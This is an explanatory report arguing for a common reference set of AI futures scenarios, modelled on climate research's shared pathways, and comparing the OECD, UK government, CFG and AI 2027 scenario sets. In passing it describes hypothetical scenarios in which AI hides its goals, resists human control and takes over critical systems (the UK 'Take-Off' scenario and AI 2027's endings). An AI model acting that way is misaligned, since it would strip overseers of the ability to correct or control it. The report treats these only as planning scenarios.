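# Proposals for a Shared Reference Set of AI Futures Scenarios

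## What a shared scenario set is and how climate research uses one

A shared reference set is a small group of scenarios, designed together, that researchers agree to use across many separate studies so that readers can compare the results. Climate researchers have used common scenarios since about 1990. Research on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) has developed without them, and a team studying how AI may affect jobs, growth or security usually starts by writing its own.

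### Two studies of fast AI progress

Two 2026 studies of the US economy around 2030 show the difficulty this causes. Both include a scenario in which AI advances very fast.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI professionals, people with a record of accurate forecasting and members of the public. Every respondent read the same three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and finish years of research in months or even days. The median economist expected GDP to grow by 3.3% a year in this scenario. Unemployment would rise from 4% in 2025 to 6% in 2030, according to a blog summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

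*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, presents a mathematical model of the economy. In its fastest scenario, "extreme change", AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the model gives GDP growth of 15.4% and unemployment of 11.9%.

The two teams' scenarios differ so much that readers can't tell from the headline figures whether the teams disagree about what fast AI progress does to an economy.

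| | Karger and colleagues, "rapid" | Korinek and colleagues, "extreme change" |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Most cognitive and physical tasks | Half of the economy's tasks, all of them cognitive |
| Robots | Can assist in any home or factory | No rapid advances |
| Adoption | Left to each respondent's judgement | Fixed: people use AI for 60% of what it could do |
| Where the figures come from | Median of economists' answers | Output of a model |
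| GDP growth | 3.3% a year, averaged over 2025–2029 | 15.4% over the twelve months to January 2030 |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 6% | 11.9% |

The study with the more capable AI has the smaller economic effect, probably in part because the two studies treat adoption differently. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described only capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay real use. Korinek and colleagues included adoption in the scenario itself. They also assumed that 90% of AI use replaces a worker's effort on a task and that AI creates no new tasks for people.

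Part of the gap in growth arises because the economists' figure is a five-year average, while the figure from Korinek and colleagues covers only the last and fastest year. Korinek and colleagues report a 2030 GDP 49.3% above that of 2024, which is about 7% a year over the whole period and still double the economists' figure. The published numbers are not enough to work out how much of the remaining gap comes from differences in AI, adoption or economics.

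Korinek and colleagues write that differing analytical frameworks make existing projections "hard to compare". To address this, they offer a model with an online tool that lets other people enter their own assumptions, but they do not ask for a common set of scenarios.

The problem is much smaller within a single study. Karger and colleagues asked all their respondents about the same three scenarios, so they could separate two sources of disagreement. They found that experts differed mainly over the economic effects of highly capable AI and less over how soon it would arrive. Nobody could separate the two using answers from two groups that had each imagined their own rapid scenario.

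Other organisations use the idea of fast progress differently. In one trajectory in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, prepared a "Fast" scenario for a workshop in July 2026. In this scenario, described in its *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026), AI improves faster than it does now, robotics also advances, and job losses outpace job creation. Because the scenario assumes job losses, it suits a workshop on how to respond to them, but a study that started from it could not report job losses as a finding.

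### The terms

A *scenario* is a coherent account of one way the future could go. People use it to ask "what if", and its author need not think it likely. Korinek and colleagues state that their scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities.

A *forecast* is a statement of what somebody expects to happen, usually with a probability. For example, the economists in Karger and colleagues' study gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the slow one 38.6%. The 3.3% growth figure combines a forecast with a scenario, because it is the growth they expected if a scenario came true. Their forecast without that assumption was 2.5%, so it is a mistake to quote 3.3% as what economists expect.

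A *scenario set* is a group of scenarios that one team designs together to cover different futures, such as a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario, or scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change. It becomes a *reference set* when researchers agree to use it in many separate studies so that their results can be compared. Even a mediocre set qualifies if it is widely used.

The *narrative* is the part of a scenario told in words. A *quantified scenario* adds numbers over time, such as growth, employment or a measure of what AI can do. Karger and colleagues' scenarios are almost entirely narrative, although they contain some precise markers. In the moderate one, for example, AI can complete almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios are quantified, including the share of tasks that AI affects each year.

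The last term is *version*, which means a numbered, dated and frozen release of a reference set that a study can cite. Without versions, two papers can name the same scenario but use different numbers. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute near Vienna, hosts the database of the common social and economic scenarios that climate researchers use. It reports that updated GDP and population projections for these scenarios came out in 2025 and that updated results from the larger models are due in 2026. Readers therefore can no longer tell which numbers a paper used if it gives only a scenario's name.

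### Common inputs for climate models

A climate model needs, as input, the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere in each future year. Physics alone can't predict that amount because it depends on what people do. If every modelling group made its own guess, nobody could tell whether two models gave different results because of their physics or their guesses, which is the same problem as with the two AI studies.

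The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) are paths of greenhouse gas concentrations over time that researchers give to all the models. The first four are labelled 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5, after their approximate warming effect in 2100 in watts per square metre, meaning how much more energy the Earth takes in than it gives off compared with pre-industrial times. When two models run the same RCP and one warms more, the difference comes from the models themselves.

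An RCP contains almost no description of society. Researchers chose the four RCPs from scenarios that modelling groups had already published. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on climate assessment edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, explains that they did not make the scenarios' social and economic assumptions consistent with one another. This hardly matters for a climate model, because the same concentration of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect whether it comes from a rich world of eight billion people or a poor one of twelve billion.

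### Five common accounts of society

The same storm does different damage in a rich country with sea walls and in a poor one without them, so researchers who study harm to people need to account for how societies develop. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five common accounts of how societies might develop over the century, arranged by how hard it would be for each world to cut its emissions and to adapt to a changed climate.

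| Pathway | Short name | Difficulty of cutting emissions | Difficulty of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainability | Low | Low |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3 | Regional rivalry | High | High |
| SSP4 | Inequality | Low | High |
| SSP5 | Fossil-fuelled development | High | Low |

Each SSP has a narrative that covers topics such as technology, inequality and how well countries cooperate. It also has projections for each country's population, GDP, education and share of people living in cities. Social scientists can use the narrative, the projections or both.

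The SSPs leave out climate change and climate policy, a design choice that bears directly on AI scenarios. Both already exist, so the SSPs would be unrealistic as predictions, but they work well as starting points. A researcher can add a policy or a flood to an SSP and compare the result with the original to measure the effect. If the SSPs already included flood damage, a flood study that used them would count that damage twice. Partnership on AI's "Fast" scenario, by contrast, already includes the harm.

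### Pairing the two in a grid

Researchers developed the climate inputs and the social accounts separately so that climate modellers did not have to wait for the social scientists. Researchers combine the two in a grid of 35 cells, with the five SSPs along one side and the levels of warming effect, now seven, along the other.

To fill a cell, a team starts with one SSP and feeds it to an *integrated assessment model*, a computer model that links the economy, energy and land use to emissions. The team first runs the model without climate policy to get a baseline path of emissions, then adds a policy, usually a carbon price, and tightens it until emissions fall far enough to reach the chosen level. The label SSP2-4.5 stands for the middle-of-the-road society limited to a warming effect of 4.5.

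Some cells stay empty because the models cannot produce a scenario that fits them. For example, in a world of regional rivalry, where countries barely cooperate, the models cannot reach the lowest forcing levels at any carbon price they can handle. Before the most recent full round of climate assessment, researchers selected eight of the filled cells for the climate models to run.

The grid lets a researcher hold the society fixed and change the warming, which isolates the effect of climate and climate policy, or hold the warming fixed and change the society. Neither comparison is possible with a single list of scenarios in which everything varies at once.

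### A flood study and an energy study

Suppose that two teams who have never met study the same country, and that both choose SSP2-4.5. All the numbers here are invented.

The flood team takes the rainfall that climate models project at the 4.5 level and the SSP2 figures for the country's population and GDP in 2080. It estimates flood damage of 6 billion dollars a year. The energy team uses the same population and GDP to work out how much power the country will need, and estimates that meeting this demand while staying on the 4.5 path will cost an extra 14 billion dollars a year. A third researcher can then add the two estimates and find that floods and the energy transition together cost the country 20 billion dollars a year, or 2% of its SSP2 GDP of 1,000 billion.

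If both teams repeat the work for SSP2-7.0, a warmer world with weaker policy, the flood figure might rise to 9 billion and the energy figure might fall to 2 billion. The extra 12 billion spent on energy would then prevent 3 billion in flood damage. That alone would not justify the spending, but teams studying heat, crops and disease can add their own figures for the same two cells.

If the flood team had used SSP3 instead, which assumes slower growth and a larger population, its estimate of 6 billion would not be comparable with the others. The total of 20 billion would then add together damages from two different futures.

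Two teams that share a scenario can add their results, but the sum may still be wrong. If both count the repair of flooded power stations, the sum is too high. SSP2's GDP projection leaves out climate damage, so neither team will notice if repeated floods make the country poorer and reduce its demand for power.

### How widely researchers use the SSPs

The fullest count available, CIESIN's *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Literature Database, v1, 2014-2019*, covers the early years. It was compiled at a Columbia University data centre and lists 1,360 articles, an average of more than 200 a year. The compilers searched Google Scholar and then checked the results by hand for papers that made substantial use of the SSPs, so a passing citation should not count. The list measures how widely the SSPs were used, but not how often anyone went on to combine the results of two papers.

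Uptake has also been uneven. Pedde, Kok and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging regional perspectives of global climate change scenarios*, reviewed 155 studies that developed regional scenarios, most of which started from the global ones. They note that climate assessments have historically relied on scenarios about emissions and how to cut them, and that research on adaptation and vulnerability has used scenarios much less. This gap matters for AI because questions about jobs and institutions resemble adaptation research more than the physics of warming.

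### The scenarios and the IPCC

People often call the SSPs and RCPs "the IPCC scenarios", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The name was once accurate. The panel produced its own scenarios for its early reports, beginning with a set of four. The set it published in 2000 had 40 scenarios, from which the authors picked six as markers for general use. (The full 40 sat in a *scenario database*, an open collection in one format; the six were the reference set.)

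In 2006 the IPCC stopped writing scenarios and left the work to researchers, who formed a consortium of modelling groups. *Scenarios* describes this as a change from producer to "catalyst". The separation was never complete, because the IPCC still sponsored meetings where researchers agreed on the scenarios' main features, and many of the same people carried on. Even so, the jobs are distinct, with some researchers writing the scenarios, others publishing studies that use them, and the IPCC assessing those studies in its reports.

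The distinction matters when people call for "an IPCC for AI". Such a panel would assess evidence, and it could do so without common scenarios, although it would then have to assess many studies like the two on jobs and growth. A common set of AI scenarios also would not need a panel of governments behind it.

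## The separate AI scenario sets that studies use now

Most AI scenario sets now in use run to about 2030, and almost all include one scenario with slow AI progress and one with fast progress. The sets differ in what else varies between scenarios, and that determines which studies could reuse them.

### Sets that vary only what AI can do

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). This working paper describes four scenarios, in which progress in the most advanced AI systems stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It does not represent the OECD's official view.

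In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. In "Progress Slows", AI quickly finishes well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days, but people still have to define the tasks and check important decisions. In "Progress Continues", AI carries out many digital projects that would take a person about a month. In "Progress Accelerates", AI matches or surpasses people in most or all kinds of thinking.

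Each scenario includes a score from 1 to 5 on each of nine AI abilities, where 5 means roughly human level. It also includes the length of task that AI can complete more than half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

| | Stalls (scores as in late 2024) | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
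| Problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation; robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Length of software task | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |

Hobbs and colleagues calculated the task lengths by extending a trend. For software engineering, they began with a measured length of 137 minutes, which was doubling every seven months. "Stalls" allows one more doubling, to about four and a half hours. "Continues" keeps the seven-month pace, which allows eight doublings before mid-2030 and gives a length of 24 days. In "Slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.

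In "Accelerates", each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". The scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, and in 2034 if each came only 3% faster. Hobbs and colleagues used these calculations alongside the research literature and interviews with nine experts.

The scenarios have no probabilities assigned to them. The experts mostly expected something like "Slows" or "Continues", but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

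The four main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Eight variants, two for each scenario, relax this assumption. In "Digital-Only AI", for instance, thinking improves quickly while robots stay at their current level. In "Forgetful AI", systems are creative and can check their own reasoning but cannot retain anything new they learn after training.

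Hobbs and colleagues leave jobs, growth, laws and ownership almost entirely open. They write that fast technical progress could go with fast public adoption, or with slow adoption and declining public acceptance. This makes the OECD set the closest thing in AI to the RCPs, because a researcher can take the capability path and add assumptions about society. The German appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* has a similar design, with three speeds of progress over the next 36 months. The institute describes these as projections of capability, not full scenarios.

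### Sets that also vary society and control

The UK government's five scenarios, published in June 2026, cover much more. They replaced a set that officials developed in 2023 and published in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. Each new scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of six uncertainties. A high security score means that AI behaves as intended and that misuse is limited, and a high displacement score means that AI mostly replaces workers.

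| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

"Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" have the same AI, which can do most of what a remote worker does. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks, firms use AI to produce more, and unemployment remains stable. In "Transformation Economy", firms automate whole roles, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. A reader can therefore compare two societies with the same AI capability, much as the climate grid allows. But the other five scores also differ between the scenarios, so a reader cannot tell whether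 concentrated ownership, weak cooperation or faster adoption caused the worse outcomes.

The choice of five scenarios rested partly on judgement. For the 2023 set, officials defined two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. For the 2026 set, officials used the same method, rewrote every scenario and separated job losses from adoption to make a sixth uncertainty. They also added "Augmented Growth", a future with new themes, to better balance risks and opportunities.

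The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, presents five scenarios in *The future of AI* (July 2025). They range from a new "AI winter", a collapse in progress and funding, to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. CFG built the scenarios by asking first whether AI that automates research drives rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and then whether one dominant actor leads development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings, so the set contains ten futures.

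"Plateau" illustrates the style with a story, told through dated events, in which companies run short of good training data in 2026 and a fictional firm, FrontierAI, stakes its future on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and cheap AI tools with modest abilities spread into daily life. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases the weights of a comparable model, and a research group removes its safeguards. A wave of automated hacking follows, and governments ban open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

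*AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has four scenarios for the G7 economies: flat AI, US-led AI, multipolar AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The first and last describe how capable AI becomes and the middle two describe who leads, so the list doesn't include a US-led AGI. CIGI also worked with the Canadian government on a scenario workshop about national security.

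Two more projects are closer to arguments in story form. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI takes over AI research and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. It ends either with the leading companies racing on and losing control of AI, or with the leading American project slowing down to make its systems safe. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, describes two pathways to 2035 that it offers as alternatives to a race. In one, AI remains a tool under close human control. In the other, many separate groups develop it and put defensive technologies first.

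### The sets side by side

The table adds the three survey scenarios of Karger and colleagues from the previous section, because one of them appears in the comparison below.

| Set | Published | Runs to | Scenarios | What separates them | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | February 2026 | Mid-2030 | 4, with 8 variants | Speed of progress in AI capability | Scores on nine abilities; task lengths |
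| UK government | June 2026 | 2030, with notes on 2040 | 5, on 3 capability trajectories | Six uncertainties, from capability to global cooperation | Scores on the six uncertainties |
| CFG | July 2025 | 2029 in "Plateau" | 5, with 10 endings | Pace of progress; concentration of control | Dates and a few figures inside the stories |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Late 2027, with endings that run to about 2030 | 1 story, 2 endings | Whether the leading project slows down | Dated estimates, such as computing power |
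| Karger and colleagues | 2026 | 2030 | 3 | Speed of progress in AI capability | A few precise markers of capability |

None of these sets contains a year-by-year path for GDP or employment. Korinek and colleagues' three economic scenarios do, but they were written for a single model.

### The fastest scenario in three sets

The OECD's "Progress Accelerates", the UK government's "Take-Off" and the "rapid" scenario that Karger and colleagues gave to economists all describe a world with fast AI progress around 2030. To compare results based on these scenarios, a reader would need to know whether they assume the same AI capabilities.

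| | OECD, "Progress Accelerates" | UK, "Take-Off" | Karger and colleagues, "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking tasks | Matches or surpasses people at most or all | Outperforms experts at virtually all, from 2029 | Surpasses people at most |
| Physical tasks | Robots do complex work in many industries but largely lag people | Robots do complex work in many industries | Surpasses people at most |
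| Scientific research | No stated change in pace | Decades of breakthroughs in a few years | Years of research in months or even days |
| Use in the economy | Could be fast or slow | Rapid, including in critical systems | Left to each respondent |
| Human control | No loss of control described | AI hides its goals and controls critical systems | Not part of the scenario |

The three scenarios are most alike on office work. In all of them, AI does most thinking tasks at least as well as people do, so a study of accountants or programmers could start from any of them with similar assumptions about what AI can do. Studies that start from different scenarios might still disagree about how many accountants lose their jobs, because only the UK scenario specifies how quickly firms adopt AI.

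The two scenarios differ on physical work. In the OECD scenario, robots still largely lag people, except for robots built for a particular job. In the economists' scenario, AI surpasses people at most physical tasks. A study of care homes would probably find a serious staff shortage under the first scenario and little need for staff under the second, and it could truthfully report either result as the effect of fast AI progress.

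The three also differ on how much AI speeds up science. One describes decades of breakthroughs in a few years, which is roughly a tenfold speed-up. Another describes years of research done in months or days. Months would be about the same speed-up, but days would mean a speed-up of hundreds of times. The OECD scenario includes AI's growing contribution to AI development but gives no figure for research in general.

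"Take-Off" differs from the other two on control. Its AI acquired a goal of resisting human control during training, and officials dismissed the warnings because of an arms race. This harm is written into the scenario, as job losses are in Partnership on AI's "Fast" scenario, so a team could not use "Take-Off" to estimate how likely fast progress is to end in a loss of control.

CFG uses "fast" in yet another way, for progress driven by AI that automates research. Hobbs and colleagues list AI's help with programming as only one of several possible drivers, along with larger training runs and new ideas from human researchers. If an AI reached the OECD's top scores through larger training runs alone, CFG's definition of fast progress would not be met.

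*AI 2027* is so much faster that it is hard to compare. Its AI far exceeds human abilities by the end of 2027, at least a year before the AI in "Take-Off" overtakes human experts. Even the OECD set includes more than one fast future. In the main "Accelerates" scenario, AI stops at roughly human level on seven of the nine abilities, while in the "Superintelligence" variant it exceeds human level on those seven. "Take-Off", in which AI has a clear advantage over experts, lies somewhere between the two.

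### The slow scenarios differ just as much

The slowest scenarios also differ between sets, so a reader who treated them as equivalent would make similar mistakes. In the OECD's "Stalls", progress levels off soon after 2025. In CFG's "Plateau", it flattens during 2026. In the UK's "Slow Burn", it slows only after 2028, by which time AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity.

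"Slow Burn" is therefore closer to the OECD's second scenario, "Slows", than to "Stalls". In both, AI works as a competent assistant on well-defined tasks, and robots stay mostly in controlled places such as factories. The UK set has no scenario in which AI progress stalls, since even its lowest capability score, 1, stands for AI that is "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026.

By then there was a good reason to leave out a stall. The UK government cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, that in February 2026 leading systems could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. The OECD paper came out that month, and its "Stalls" scenario has a limit of about four hours in 2030. Hobbs and colleagues had used information only up to October 2025. The METR estimate covers only software tasks, completed about half the time, so it does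 not rule out a stall in other abilities, but it was already above the scenario's 2030 limit for software.

### Scales and units that look alike

The OECD and UK sets both score AI from 1 to 5, but the scales measure different things. On the OECD scale, a 5 means that AI is roughly as good as a person, whatever the year. On the UK scale, 1 and 5 are the lowest and highest outcomes that officials considered plausible for 2030, and a 5 means that AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities. If officials revised the UK set in 2028, the same AI could receive a different score.

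Units of time cause a less visible problem. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, or roughly 730 hours, which includes every hour of the day and night. A person working 40 hours a week would need 18 weeks to work that long. The paper also counts a day as 24 hours of work, so the 24-day software project in "Continues" would take that person about 15 weeks.

In the UK's middle trajectory, AI completes tasks that could take an experienced person "a month or longer", but "month" is not defined. Most readers will assume a working month of about 160 hours. The two middle scenarios look the same on this point, but one "month" may be more than four times as long as the other.

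### Futures that some sets leave out

Several futures appear in only one or two of the sets, and some that matter for policy are hard to find in any of them.

Uneven progress, in which AI becomes excellent at some things and remains poor at others, is covered mainly by the OECD set. Its "Digital-Only AI" scenario combines very capable software with weak robots and includes scores, which would be useful for a study of warehouses or hospitals. In the UK set, robots improve at the same pace as everything else.

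Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are widely available in the UK's "Open Frontier" and in the second ending of CFG's "Plateau". Cyberattacks increase greatly in both, but in "Open Frontier" open models also bring considerable productivity gains and make smaller countries less dependent on the United States. The OECD scenarios don't include access to models, so a study of open models would have to add it.

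The UK set has only one scenario with the most capable AI, and it scores 1 on both security and cooperation. The set therefore has no future in which progress is very fast and AI stays under control, so testing a plan against all five scenarios would not show how it would fare in such a world. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* comes closer, but it involves a concentration of power that few people would find reassuring.

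The UK set also has no scenario in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it. Officials acknowledge that their scenarios generally assume that better AI leads to wider use, and that laws, culture or limited access could prevent this. The OECD paper mentions the combination of high capability and low use but gives it no scenario of its own.

The sets also treat government action differently. UK officials left out any new policy by their own government, much as the SSPs leave out climate policy. Other governments still act in the UK scenarios, for example by agreeing on safety standards in "Augmented Growth". CFG's "Plateau" includes laws and new security bodies in its plot. One ending already bans publishing large models, so a researcher could not use it to test that ban.

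### Does anyone reuse the OECD's trajectories?

The strongest candidate for reuse is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by a large international group of experts, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. On its web page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which also presents the scenarios paper, the OECD says the paper "contributed empirical foresight" to that edition. Hobbs and colleagues thank the Safety Report's writing team for discussions and input, and they interviewed Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report.

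This is good evidence that the two projects shared material, and the acknowledgements suggest that the sharing went both ways. It is weaker evidence for a reference set. The OECD's statement does not make clear whether the Safety Report kept the four scenarios with their definitions and numbers or only drew on the analysis behind them. The teams also worked together, so their sharing does not show that the scenarios would work for researchers who have never met, as a reference set must.

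The UK scenarios also share wording with the OECD paper. In both "Progress Accelerates" and the UK's fastest trajectory, AI-guided robots handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". The middle trajectories are also very similar, with people setting the direction and bounds while AI works towards an objective with considerable autonomy. The UK government lists Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed its scenarios. Direct borrowing is the most likely explanation for the similarities.

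The UK set borrows from the OECD's, but the two are not interchangeable. The OECD's sentence about robots adds that they largely lag people unless developers built them for the role, and the UK version leaves this out. The UK set also uses its own scores instead of the OECD's nine, and has three trajectories instead of four. A researcher could not simply attach the OECD's numbers to the UK's fastest trajectory.

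CFG drew on some of the same evidence, including the research group Epoch AI's work on the growth of computing power and an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report. Hobbs and colleagues and the UK government also rely on Epoch AI's data. These scenario sets draw on much of the same research but divide up the future differently.

The British government has gone furthest in reusing scenarios. Its scientific advisers want the five scenarios to serve as a "shared baseline" for long-term planning, and the health department has already adapted them. The department kept the scenarios' structure but assumed very capable AI, so it used only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". It then extended these three further into the future and revised them after interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. Its results can be compared with those of another department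 that uses the same three scenarios, but they don't cover how health policy would fare if AI progress slowed.

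## The case for one common set

Hardly anyone has asked for a common set of AI scenarios that separate research teams would use. If an explicit proposal exists in print, it is obscure. Several groups have made similar requests that are easy to mistake for this one. Some want the departments of one government to share scenarios, some want AI added to the scenarios climate researchers already have, and others want better shared forecasting tools.

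### The nearest things to a proposal

The UK government wants its departments to plan from the same five scenarios. It encourages policy teams to add detail for their own field and ask, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" It also hopes other governments, companies and civil society will find the set useful, but does not ask researchers to adopt it.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments collect AI crisis scenarios in a library and check whether they could respond to each one. They argue that allies could exchange such a library freely because it describes threats and contains no secret intelligence. The proposal covers sharing only between governments that plan for crises.

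CFG names the SSPs as one of the models for its own scenarios. It took from them the idea of setting AI within wider patterns of governance, inequality and environmental pressure, but not the practice of having many studies use the same set.

Economists would gain a lot from common scenarios, but Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) do not list them among the methods in their research agenda on the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the whole economy. The methods they do list include theoretical models, new economic indicators, studies of individual tasks and simulations with AI agents. Korinek is, however, also first author of the Anthropic working paper that describes existing projections as hard to compare.

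In July 2026, the same three economists and Tom Cunningham organised a public statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Sixteen Nobel laureates signed it, and two days later it had almost 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories call for research into the economics of such AI and for institutions to steer it, but signing the statement does not show support for a common set of scenarios.

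### Putting AI into the climate scenarios

The clearest request about a common set concerns the SSPs. In *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways*, a short commentary in *One Earth*, Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) call on climate researchers to build AI into them. They argue that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs, including economic growth and education, and is developing so fast that it could soon make the present scenarios obsolete. Three of the four work at SEI, an environmental research institute in Stockholm.

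Some researchers have started on this. In *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Fan, Wilson, Carlsen and colleagues use past data from 62 countries to project how far digital technology would spread in each SSP. The preprint *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* notes that recent assessments of how to cut emissions leave out AI's effects, and offers a new scenario framework that uses expert judgments of how large these effects might be up to 2040.

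This work would improve climate researchers' common set, but it would not give AI researchers one of their own. Climate researchers designed the SSPs for questions that run to 2100, and somebody who studies AI and jobs in 2030 would find little difference between them. Pairing each SSP with an AI future that suits its society would also prevent researchers from holding the society fixed and varying only the AI, the kind of comparison that makes the climate grid useful.

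### Shared tools for forecasting

Most of the requests concern forecasting. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked experts what researchers in this field should work on. Each expert suggested questions, the team summarised them, and the experts then scored the whole list from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 gave scores.

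| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How do we best validate forecasts of AI progress? | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| What are the most plausible paths for transformative AI? | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| What are the most probable AI development scenarios? | 4.11 | 2.86 |
| How can we improve conventions for forecasting questions and answers? | 3.30 | 3.51 |
| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

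The experts thought scenarios were important and hard to get right, but the question they scored asked which scenarios were most probable, so it was a request for a forecast. The question about better conventions, the closest to a common standard, scored well below average for importance. Only eight to ten people scored each of these questions, so small differences mean little, but the scores show no demand for shared scenarios in 2020.

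Gruetzemacher and colleagues did suggest that researchers share a single repository for data on every proposed indicator of AI progress. They also thought AI forecasters needed clear definitions of their terms, and they noted that much of the work on AI's possible paths circulated only on platforms such as Google Docs, where outsiders cannot build on it.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk from AI, has since argued for using scenarios on the grounds that nobody can forecast AI reliably. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Experienced forecasters have trouble too. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis. In another tournament, forecasters and experts argued for months over the risk from AI, and neither group persuaded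 the other. Convergence Analysis concludes that people planning for AI should test each strategy against several plausible futures, alongside any forecasting they do.

This argument works just as well if every team writes its own scenarios. Convergence Analysis states that no single set of parameters (the features of the world that vary between scenarios) is correct, and that the right choice depends on the research.

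Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a mathematical model of how AI automation affects the economy, and anyone can run it online with their own assumptions. Its users all use the same equations, but they don't share a scenario unless they also agree on the inputs.

The longest list of requests comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for predicting when AGI will arrive and makes eight recommendations. None is for a common set of scenarios. The closest is that planners should treat forecasts as a way to structure scenarios. Defence planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is.

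In the research agenda near the end of the report, Sarma and colleagues call for a shared record of the assumptions in the leading forecasting models, so that researchers can see which assumptions make the models differ. They also want common formats for forecasting questions and common rules for deciding how each question came out. But they ask for more competing models with different structures too, writing that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus".

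### Real disagreement and different questions

The case for a common set therefore has to draw on arguments that people have made for other purposes. Some of the best evidence is in the RAND report. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers asked when machines would outperform people at every task and when labour would be fully automated, which requires people to put the machines to work. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. Two teams that had each asked one of these questions would have appeared to disagree by 69 years. Sarma and colleagues report that even with one definition, the framing of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

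A scenario is far more open to this kind of confusion than a question about one date, as the differences between the fastest AI scenarios show. Standard questions would solve the problem for surveys but would do little for two teams estimating the effect of AI on tax revenue, because each team needs a complete scenario for its model.

Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. Working from common scenarios would not make experts agree, but any disagreement that remained would be worth studying.

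### Work that other teams can build on

Teams that write scenarios repeat a good deal of one another's work but produce different sets. Several use morphological analysis. The UK government used it in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, to narrow 32 combinations of uncertainties to five scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which presents CFG's five scenarios, also combined the method with expert consultation. In a study reviewed by Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues began with 14 uncertainties and over 15 million possible combinations, surveyed experts and ended with four scenarios.

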